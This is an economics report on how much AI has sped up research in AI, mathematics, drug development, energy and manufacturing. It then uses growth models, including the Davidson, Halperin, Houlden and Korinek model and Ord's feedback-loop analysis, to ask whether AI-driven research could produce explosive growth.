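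AI might also make some slow tasks unnecessary, or get more from each experiment. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed expected that better experimental design and choice of projects would get considerably more out of limited computing power. In drug development, picking better compounds could mean fewer failed trials. If each dollar spent on experiments taught researchers twice as much, the ceiling in the example would double from about 2 to 4, even though AI still couldn't do any of the experiments.

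The fixed-task formula is a reasonable guide to how much AI can speed up today's drug development process over a few years. Over several decades, the speedup depends on how far researchers can redesign that process to need fewer or quicker experiments, and this is probably the most important uncertainty for experimental fields.

### Double bottlenecks

A slow step can hold back a field, and a slow field can hold back the economy. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Health is an example of the second bottleneck. Curing one kind of cancer adds fewer years of life if people still die of heart disease or dementia, so a large gain in longevity requires progress against many diseases.

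Suppose productivity initially grows 1% a year everywhere, and AI that is 100 times as productive then makes research 48 times faster in a sector with 10% of spending and 1.9 times faster in the other 90%. If each sector's productivity growth rises by the same factor and stays at the new rate, aggregate productivity growth jumps to about 6.5% a year. If σ *between the sectors* is also 0.5, the fast sector's share of spending drops to about 1% in ten years, and aggregate growth falls to 2.4%. By then the slow sector accounts for almost four fifths of aggregate growth.

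The example leaves out diminishing returns to research, which would lower growth further, and any benefit to the slow field from advances in the fast one. A lasting tenfold rise in growth would require AI to remove bottlenecks in a large share of research fields, including those that depend on experiments.

A smaller speed-up would still matter if it reached most of the economy. Jones considers a rise in total factor productivity growth from its historical 1.8% a year to 2.6%, the same 1.44-fold increase as above. Over 150 years, that would raise living standards about fifty-fold instead of fifteen-fold. But one-off speed-ups fade, so AI would have to keep making research more productive throughout that period.

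## How much AI has sped up research in software, biology, energy and manufacturing

Progress has measurably sped up in two fields, AI research and mathematics, where most of the work is done on computers. In other fields, most of the evidence is about AI doing particular research tasks, such as proposing a molecule or screening a list of materials. A field can use AI for many such tasks without progressing faster, because its other, slow tasks still take as long as before. Even when research does speed up, its results may take years to reach buyers if a new drug needs trials or a new reactor needs a permit.

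### How much of AI research agents now do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often AI agents finish the work that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest.

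Independent tests also show fast gains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025, has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and is now 27 hours for the best public models. These are mostly software tasks with answers that are easy to check. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR, the evaluation group behind the tests, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

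*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' judgement in choosing experiments. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

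The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so the speed at which models reach a good result is improving much faster than the quality of their final results. The tasks also give quick, checkable feedback, which a lot of research doesn't.

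Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. This matches a rating of 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far AI automates each. Anthropic's figure weights tasks by human working time, and some of the ratings come from Claude.

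If AI could do an unlimited amount of that 26% but gave no help with the rest, the first section's ceiling on research capacity would be 0.74⁻², or about 1.8 times, with σ = 0.5 between research tasks.

### Whether AI research itself has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how much AI has sped up research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

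Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times as fast using the 1.4 figure.

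Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Earlier estimates were lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year and Anthropic's figure of at least 1.5 from six weeks before METR's report.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of overall progress means AI has sped up researchers far more than twofold. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these count equally and the elasticity of substitution between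 them (σ) is 1, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times.

That chain is sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.5 and with equal weights, unlimited labour with a fixed amount of experimental computing would only double the pace of research, short of even 2.5. More efficient experiments could make up the difference. If AI also got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of computing, as in the TasteVal tasks, the maximum speed-up would rise from 2 to 4.6.

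Researchers at OpenAI seem to value their agents at much less than a tenfold speed-up. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents let a team do about 1.7 times as much per person (1/0.6). Some of the gap between 1.7 and 10 may come from what people counted, since a tenfold gain in coding is worth less than a tenfold gain in everything a team does.

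Self-reports deserve some suspicion. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR doubts that the true gain is so large. In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved too much since then for the trial to show how AI affects speed today, but people can probably still misjudge how much it helps them.

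For a simulation, it seems reasonable to assume that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 2 in late 2026, and to test sensitivity with values up to 3. This range doesn't apply to the whole software industry. The index measures how well models do on benchmarks, and a point on it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of output. OpenAI also warned in an earlier report, from September, that overall progress probably lags behind the report's counts of code and experiments, because AI research has many other potential bottlenecks.

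Some of the acceleration hasn't reached customers yet. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one large jump at an otherwise steady pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Epoch AI had earlier found acceleration across the industry in three capability measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

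### Mathematics without laboratories

Mathematics has almost no physical steps, so it shows what AI can do for a field when experiments don't slow it down. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The yearly rate was more than 60 times the average for those years and 16 times that of the best earlier year. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

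In October OpenAI released results on 372 open math problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an internal model, and the computing cost was low. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. They very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total comes to about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

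I would be wary of putting a 60-fold speed-up into a growth model. The list of famous problems is fixed, and at the recent pace AI would finish all 100 in about another year. The count also leaves out other work mathematicians do, such as posing good questions and building theories. People then have to check and absorb the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

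In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use yet for any of the October results in mathematics, though he expects some of the ideas to have practical value once people understand them. A multi-sector model would therefore need a separate estimate of how much advances in mathematics help other fields.

### Drugs still wait for patients

Evidence from the laboratory sciences is much more limited. OpenAI describes its examples of GPT-5 helping scientists as curated cases, not a systematic sample. A later report, OpenAI (2026), describes fast growth in scientists' use of its models, but more use doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

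Drug design has the clearest task-level gains. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule, reported taking 12 to 18 months to find a drug candidate, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. If those figures are right, the company completes this step roughly two to three times as fast as usual.

Its most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, describe a 12-week trial with 71 patients. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. The confidence intervals overlap, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. Testing in people began around the start of 2022, so the first sign of whether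 the drug works took almost three years.

Other results through 2025 were mixed. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which chemists found with large-scale physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in two late-stage trials. Recursion, which looks for drugs by using AI to analyse images of cells, dropped its lead drug after early signs of benefit failed to hold up. At the end of 2025, no AI-designed drug had regulatory approval.

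*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. Only 4 of 10 passed phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. AI may be producing safer molecules without yet being better at picking the right target, although ten drugs are too few to be sure.

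The cost and length of clinical trials limit the benefit of designing drugs faster. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) studied 106 drugs from ten companies. Including spending on failed drugs, a company spent about $1.4 billion for each approved drug, before financing costs, and 69% of that went to clinical trials. A drug took about 31 months to go from synthesis to its first human test and another 97 months to reach approval.

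If AI made everything before human trials free and instant, Benjamin Jones's formula would give a 2.1-fold research speed-up (0.69⁻²) at σ = 0.5. This assumes companies could use the money they save to speed up trials. If trials took as long as before, development time would fall from 128 months to 97, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

AI could also help by raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials. In the DiMasi data, about 60% of drugs passed phase 1. If that rose to the rate for the AI-discovered molecules, 21 in 24, the same number of candidates would produce almost 1.5 times as many approvals, provided later success rates didn't change. But more drugs would then enter the later, more expensive phases. There is no reliable estimate of how much AI has sped up biology as a whole. In drug development, a speedup of more than about 2 times would require AI to change the trials.

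### Energy research and the wait to build

In energy, AI has mostly sped up the search for materials. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory narrowed 32 million candidates for a battery material down to 18 in about 80 hours. They then made and tested one that could use up to 70% less lithium. Getting from the search to a working prototype took under nine months, nearly all of it spent on work after the 80-hour screening, and commercial production would require much more development.

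Long lists of predicted materials can also overstate AI's contribution to research. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 381,000 new stable crystals in 2023. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, who wrote it as a doctoral student there. The paper reported that AI had led scientists at a large company to discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and produce 17% more new product prototypes, which would have covered all the stages a simulation needs. Nobody should use these numbers, though they still turn up in discussions of AI and growth.

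Fusion research uses AI for prediction and control. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used a machine-learning model to estimate a 74% chance of ignition before their December 2022 laser experiment, which was the first to release more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Such predictions reduce the number of failed experiments, but engineers still have to build the machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems began building its SPARC test reactor in 2021 and, as of 2025, planned to switch it on in 2027.

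Established energy technologies also take years to deploy. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical US power project completed in 2023 took about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, up from less than two years in 2008. Only 19% of the projects that requested a connection between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. Full federal environmental reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 averaged four and a half years. Construction of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia began in 2013, and they started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

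The effect of such delays on growth depends on whether each design builds on the last. If designs are independent, a five-year wait only postpones the gains. If research became ten times as fast today, the economy would get the full increase five years later. But if engineers need to run one plant before they can design a better one, the wait becomes part of research. With two years of design and five of construction, instant design would shorten the cycle from seven years to five, making research only 1.4 times as fast. Solar panels are closer to the first case, since companies can test new cells in a laboratory, and large reactors are closer to the second.

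### Automated laboratories and factories

Manufacturing research might benefit from "self-driving" laboratories, where AI picks the next experiment and robots run it. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) surveyed published results and found that the median system needed a sixth as many experiments as a reference method to reach the same result. The reference is often random sampling, which a good chemist would beat, so the speed-up over human researchers is probably less than sixfold.

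In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days with hardly any human help. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis had often misidentified the products.

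A manufacturing process that works in a laboratory still has to work at full scale, with cheap materials and very few defects. TSMC began building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and started high-volume production there in late 2024, even though it already made similar chips in Taiwan. Factories aren't adding robots much faster either. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, nearly the same as the year before.

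No reliable figure exists for how much AI has sped up manufacturing or energy research. A simulation should probably start both speedup multipliers near 1 and test higher values, instead of using the sixfold gain from laboratories or the twofold gain from AI research.

### How fast ideas get harder to find in each field

How long a speed-up lasts depends on β, which measures how quickly returns to research diminish. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated β for several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its research input, which is spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity falls when a field needs more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

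The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, reports that each doubling now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. For the US economy as a whole, research input has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

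The last two columns below apply the relation from the first section, in which a lasting increase in research effort by some factor eventually multiplies technology by that factor to the power $r$. They assume λ = 1, so $r$ is 1/β.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Lasting gain in technology from a 2-fold research speed-up | From a 10-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 6.8% | 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
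| Semiconductor TFP | 5.6% | 0.4 | 5.7 times | 320 times |
| US agriculture | 3.7% | 2.2 | 37% | 2.8 times |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 10–17% | 38–67% |
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | 25% | 2.1 times |

Doubling the speed of research would eventually bring far more progress in chips than in corn, even though research productivity has fallen at fairly similar rates in both. Moore's law has required much more research, but chip technology has improved by about 35% a year, so each doubling of technology has made further progress only slightly harder. Corn yields have grown by only one or two per cent a year, so progress has become much harder for each doubling in yields.

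The first column shows roughly how fast the extra growth from a speed-up fades. After a doubling, half of that extra growth would be gone in about six years for chips and eight for the whole economy. The very large long-run gains for chips would therefore take decades to arrive, and physical limits on transistors might well stop them before then.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues tracked new drugs and years of life saved, but neither measure gives a β that fits this table. The number of new drugs approved per unit of research fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, with some recovery after 2007. For heart disease, the years of life saved per unit of research fell by 3.7% a year when they measured research by publications and by 7.2% when they used clinical trials. If AI made drug research twice as productive, it would undo about 20 years of the decline in new drugs per unit of research.

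### The challenge from firm data

Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Their study, summarized by EIG, uses more than forty years of data on US firms' research spending, patents and growth. They find that firms now get at least as many patents per research dollar as before, and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has stayed fairly stable. However, a common trend in the growth of all firms, whether or not they innovate, has weakened. EIG suggests three possible causes: slower spread of ideas from leading firms, slower growth in the labour supply, and large companies using political influence to hold back rivals.

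Patents count ideas imperfectly because firms can split one invention into several patents or file patents to block competitors. The stable link between patents and firm growth partly reduces this concern. But a firm can also grow by taking customers from other firms, whose losses offset its gains in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues' aggregate figures avoid this problem, though they can't separate the effect of harder research from that of a general drag on growth.

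Suppose growth is 1% a year, with new ideas adding 2 points and a common drag subtracting 1, and AI doubles research productivity once. If Fort and colleagues are right and firms' gains add up across the economy, ideas would add 4 points and growth would rise to 3% as long as research stayed at the higher level. With Bloom and colleagues' aggregate β of 3.1 and no separate drag, growth would jump to 2% and then drift back towards 1%, leaving output 25% higher than it would have been.

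EIG interprets the firm data more pessimistically, arguing that more ideas might not produce a boom while the drag remains. That would be right if the drag grew as ideas increased, for example because other firms could adopt only a limited number of new methods each year. A faster field would then accumulate unused inventions, and speeding up adoption would increase growth more than speeding up research further.

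## Software research linked to other research in the Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model

Aghion and colleagues wrote an equation in which cognitive technology speeds up physical technology, but they didn't estimate the strength of that link. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek built a model around such links and quantified them in a May 2026 working paper. They simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of all other work, and its output becomes infinite in about six years.

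Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, find that unlimited software would raise GDP by only 1–2%. They treat software as a product that takes a small share of spending. In the new model, better software means more AI workers, who can also work in laboratories, chip design and factories. The models also differ greatly in σ between tasks, which is 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's main case and 1 in the six-year simulation.

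### Four sectors that share AI labour

The model has three research sectors and one production sector. Software research lets AI do more work with the same amount of computing. Hardware research lets chips do more calculations. General research, which includes biology, energy and manufacturing research, raises total factor productivity in everything else. The production sector makes a single final good, which people can consume or invest in machines and chips. AI can work in all four sectors.

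The amount of AI labour, $Z$, depends on the quality of software $S$, the quality of each chip $H$ and the number of chips $C$:

$$Z=S\times H\times C$$

If AI does a fraction $f_x$ of the tasks in sector $x$, people and AI combine into effective labour as follows:

$$\hat L_x=L_x^{\,1-f_x}\,Z_x^{\,f_x}$$

Here $L_x$ is the number of people in the sector and $Z_x$ is the AI labour assigned to it. The function is Cobb-Douglas, with σ = 1 between tasks. Each research sector has the idea production function from the first section, with effective labour as research effort. Output depends on TFP, capital and effective labour, and labour earns 60% of income.

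In this model, better software contributes to other research, such as biology, by letting the same chips run more AI workers in those fields, rather than by giving biologists new ideas. AI workers also improve software and chips, which creates a feedback loop. Investment creates a second loop because when AI raises output, either by making goods or by improving general technology, the economy can afford more chips, which run still more AI workers.

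To see whether the loops are strong enough for explosive growth, suppose AI labour rises by 1% and stays there. In a research field where AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks, effort rises by $f$%, and the field's technology eventually rises by its returns to research, $r$, times that amount. The four sectors respond like this:

- Software has returns of about 1, so its quality rises by 1 × $f_{\text{software}}$ per cent.
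- Chips have returns of 5, which comes from Bloom and co-authors' figures for Moore's law, so chip quality rises by 5 × $f_{\text{hardware}}$ per cent.
- General research has returns of 0.32, from the same economists' estimate for the whole US economy. Each 1% of TFP raises output by 1/0.6, or 1.67%, once investment has caught up. Output therefore rises by 0.53 × $f_{\text{general}}$ per cent.
- In production, 1% more effective labour raises output by 0.6% at first and by 1% after capital has caught up, so output rises by 1 × $f_{\text{output}}$ per cent.

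Spending on chips rises in line with output, so all four responses add to AI labour. If they add more than the 1% that started the process, the next round is bigger than the first, and growth is explosive. The condition is

$$f_{\text{output}}+1\cdot f_{\text{software}}+5\cdot f_{\text{hardware}}+0.53\cdot f_{\text{general}}>1$$

The left-hand side works as a score. Neither the investment rate nor population growth affects it, though both affect how quickly anything happens.

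General research, which includes biology, energy and manufacturing, has the smallest coefficient. Even if AI did every task in it, the score would be only 0.53. The slow fields therefore do little to start an explosion in this model, and matter mostly because an explosion affects output through them.

Automation has the largest effect in chip research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in the production of final goods. By the paper's coefficients, the effect is five times that of automating a final goods task and roughly ten times that of automating a general research task.

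If AI did the same fraction of tasks in all four sectors, growth would become explosive at 1/7.53, or about 13%. The column adds that 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, so the effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold. (With the rounded coefficients above, the doubling comes at about 7%.)

### From software alone to the whole economy

The simulated cases differ mainly in how much of software research AI does:

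| Tasks AI does | From output | From software | From hardware | From general research | Score | Time until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Never |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 | About 6 years |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.13 | About 16 years |
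| 13.3% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 1.00 | Never |

In the first case, AI does all software research and the score is exactly 1. Output growth doesn't change, because no other sector uses AI. Software still improves, and with returns of 1, its growth rate depends only on the number and quality of chips. If those keep growing steadily, software's growth rate rises without end.

Five per cent automation everywhere else changes the outcome completely. It adds 0.33 to the score, and 0.25 of that comes from chip research. Production and general research together add less than 0.08. The explosion therefore happens almost entirely inside computing, where software and chips improve each other, and the investment loop contributes very little to it. (One sentence in the paper has the six and sixteen years the wrong way round. The figure captions have them right, and the abstract also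 gives six years for the faster case.)

The score exceeds 1 by 0.33 in the six-year case and by 0.13 in the sixteen-year case, so in both the waiting time is close to 2 divided by the excess. If this rough rule holds nearer the threshold, a score of 1.05 would mean a wait of about 40 years. Davidson and colleagues also warn in the column that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to get there.

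### How much AI labour it takes to double output

When AI does only 5% of production, output grows much more slowly than AI labour. Effective labour in production rises with $Z^{0.05}$, so a tenfold increase in AI labour raises output by about 12% once capital has adjusted. Doubling output through AI labour alone requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much of it. Advances in general research reduce that number in the long run, but they arrive slowly.

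The six-year result requires software and chips to improve by many factors of ten without reaching any limit. Few people who use such models expect infinite output, so what matters is how far along the path the equations stay accurate. Here they would have to stay accurate through a millionfold increase before output doubled.

Recent history offers a rough check on the assumption that σ is 1. According to the column, the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, has doubled every seven months since 2022. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends increase AI labour roughly tenfold a year. If AI had done just 1% of production tasks throughout that period, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that it would have added 1.4 percentage points a year to output growth, before any extra investment. US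 TFP normally grows by about 1% a year, so its growth rate would have more than doubled.

A change that large would have been hard to miss. It may not have appeared because AI did far less than 1% of production tasks. Much of the new computing also went into training models instead of running them, and the efficiency figure is for training too. But a simpler explanation is that σ is below 1, so the tasks that people still do limit the gains from a huge increase in AI labour on a few tasks.

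### The dispute over returns to software research

The score depends heavily on the returns to software research, since software accounts for 1 of the 1.33 in the fast case. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides from April 2025 by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, takes its estimates of these returns from *Estimating Idea Production*. The estimates are 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.3 for other software, based mainly on evidence from computer vision. The value of 1 in the explosion condition lies between them.

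Chess and image recognition are convenient to study because both have long records of progress on a fixed task, but they are narrow fields that relatively few people worked on. Neither closely resembles training a large language model, which takes far more computing power and has to produce a model that serves many purposes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets its own estimate beside published ones, including those from Ege Erdil and colleagues (the chess figure that the slides also use), from Davidson and Houlden, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last two columns of the table put each estimate into the explosion condition, with AI doing 5% of the work outside software:

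| Evidence on software | Returns to research (uncertainty range) | Score if AI does all software research | Score if AI does 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (*Efficiency vs Capability*) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 1.59 | 1.33 |
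| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 2.22 | 1.84 |

With full automation of software research, all the central estimates give explosive growth, because returns only have to exceed 0.67. With 80% automation, returns have to exceed 0.84, and the chess estimate is slightly below that. Four of the five uncertainty ranges extend below 0.84, so the data don't rule out a score under 1.

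The estimates all compare how fast software improved with how fast research inputs grew, as in the first section. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses continuous yearly rates. AI's efficiency at a fixed task grew by 0.92 a year and research staff at leading laboratories grew by 0.86 a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The two rates cover different periods, and the efficiency figure is an average of four sources whose figures differ widely.

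One of those sources would overturn the six-year result by itself. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations to measure how much each one helped. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the model contributed a factor of 2,700, and those independent of size contributed only about 2.6, or 0.09 a year. If AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could rely on only the size-independent gains, returns to software research would be about 0.1, and the score in the fast case would be 0.43.

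That reading is probably too pessimistic for this model, since the number of chips doesn't stay fixed. But software and computing improved together for years, so it's hard to tell from historical data how much software would have improved alone. *Efficiency vs Capability* finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion in software research, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

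The other main disagreement is about experiments. In the model, AI labour stands for all research effort, so researchers never run short of computing power for experiments. One reply, in the 2025 slides, is that an algorithm twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips. This holds if useful experiments stay the same size. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments.

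Whether better software helps with experiments as well as labour can determine whether growth is explosive. Suppose labour and experiments count equally in software research, with σ = 1 between them. The coefficient on software is 1 if better software helps with both, but 0.5 if it adds only labour. The lower coefficient reduces the score in the fast case from 1.33 to 0.83, so growth is no longer explosive.

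Whitfill and Wu tested the question with company data, but the two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow this way. Small tests can already predict some results at larger scales, and more research might improve those predictions.

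Chan and colleagues are more confident about diminishing returns. Using Ho and Whitfill's range of about 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed it. An earlier piece from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, was more cautious. Based on Halperin and Houlden's mathematics, it put the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

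An even chance for software seems about right, because the published central estimates fall on both sides of 1 and have large errors. In a July note on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, METR's researchers say that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the feedback process, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

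### Chips, investment and the time each step takes

The coefficient of 5 for chip research describes the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and co-authors' figures for the TFP of the semiconductor industry imply returns of about 2.5. With that value, the uniform threshold rises from 13% to 20%, and the case with 80% of software research automated is almost exactly at the threshold. The fast case's score falls from 1.33 to 1.20, which by the rough rule above means about ten years instead of six. Neither value accounts for a physical limit to chips.

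The simulations use investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, both higher than the current US rate of about a fifth of GDP. These higher rates make explosive growth arrive sooner but don't affect whether it happens. An appendix to the paper gives a slower path. Davidson and colleagues call the six-year simulation a back-of-the-envelope illustration, and it's best to treat six years as the fast end of what the model can produce.

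According to the slides, the model leaves out several sources of delay, including the time it takes to build things and the cost of adjusting the capital stock quickly. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than three years from the start of construction to reach high-volume production, which is over half of the simulated period. Since chip research does most to push the model above the threshold, a lag of a few years between a better chip design and a working chip would matter a great deal.

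Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turns this into a general objection to models that predict infinite output at a particular date. In those models, progress feeds back continuously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) instead treats the feedback as a series of loops that each take some time. In each loop, an AI system helps to train its successor, which then starts work. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many loops to fit in before that date. If every loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however much each loop adds.

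Ord illustrates loops that keep getting shorter with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computers double their speed in two years, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The speed becomes infinite after four years. If instead no doubling can take less than three months, about the length of a large training run, the doublings come after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. Computers are then 32 times as fast after four years and improve 16-fold every year after that.

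That is still extremely fast. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the loops, settle at a much faster steady rate when they can't get any shorter, and later level off. But a 32-fold increase in AI labour would have a modest effect on the wider economy, raising output by 19% if 5% of production were automated.

Feedback loops also differ greatly in how long they take. Ord estimates that improving the software around a model takes seconds, developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The Davidson model does not include this difference between its software and chip-quality loops. A version with a delay for each sector would probably show software advancing rapidly for some years before chips and factories responded.

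### One final good

The model's economy makes only one final good, so spending can't shift towards slow sectors. This rules out the Baumol effect between goods, which dominated the two-sector economy in the first section. In the model, AI that does 5% of production tasks raises the output of the whole economy, although in practice it might do 40% of the tasks in some industries and almost none in others.

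Suppose AI did all its production work in industries that account for 10% of spending. If the elasticity of substitution between goods (σ) is 0.5 and labour and capital stay where they are, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output could rise by at most about 11%, even if those industries became infinitely productive. The same 5% average could therefore lead to infinite output or to a gain of about 11%, depending on how AI's work is spread across industries and how easily buyers substitute one good for another.

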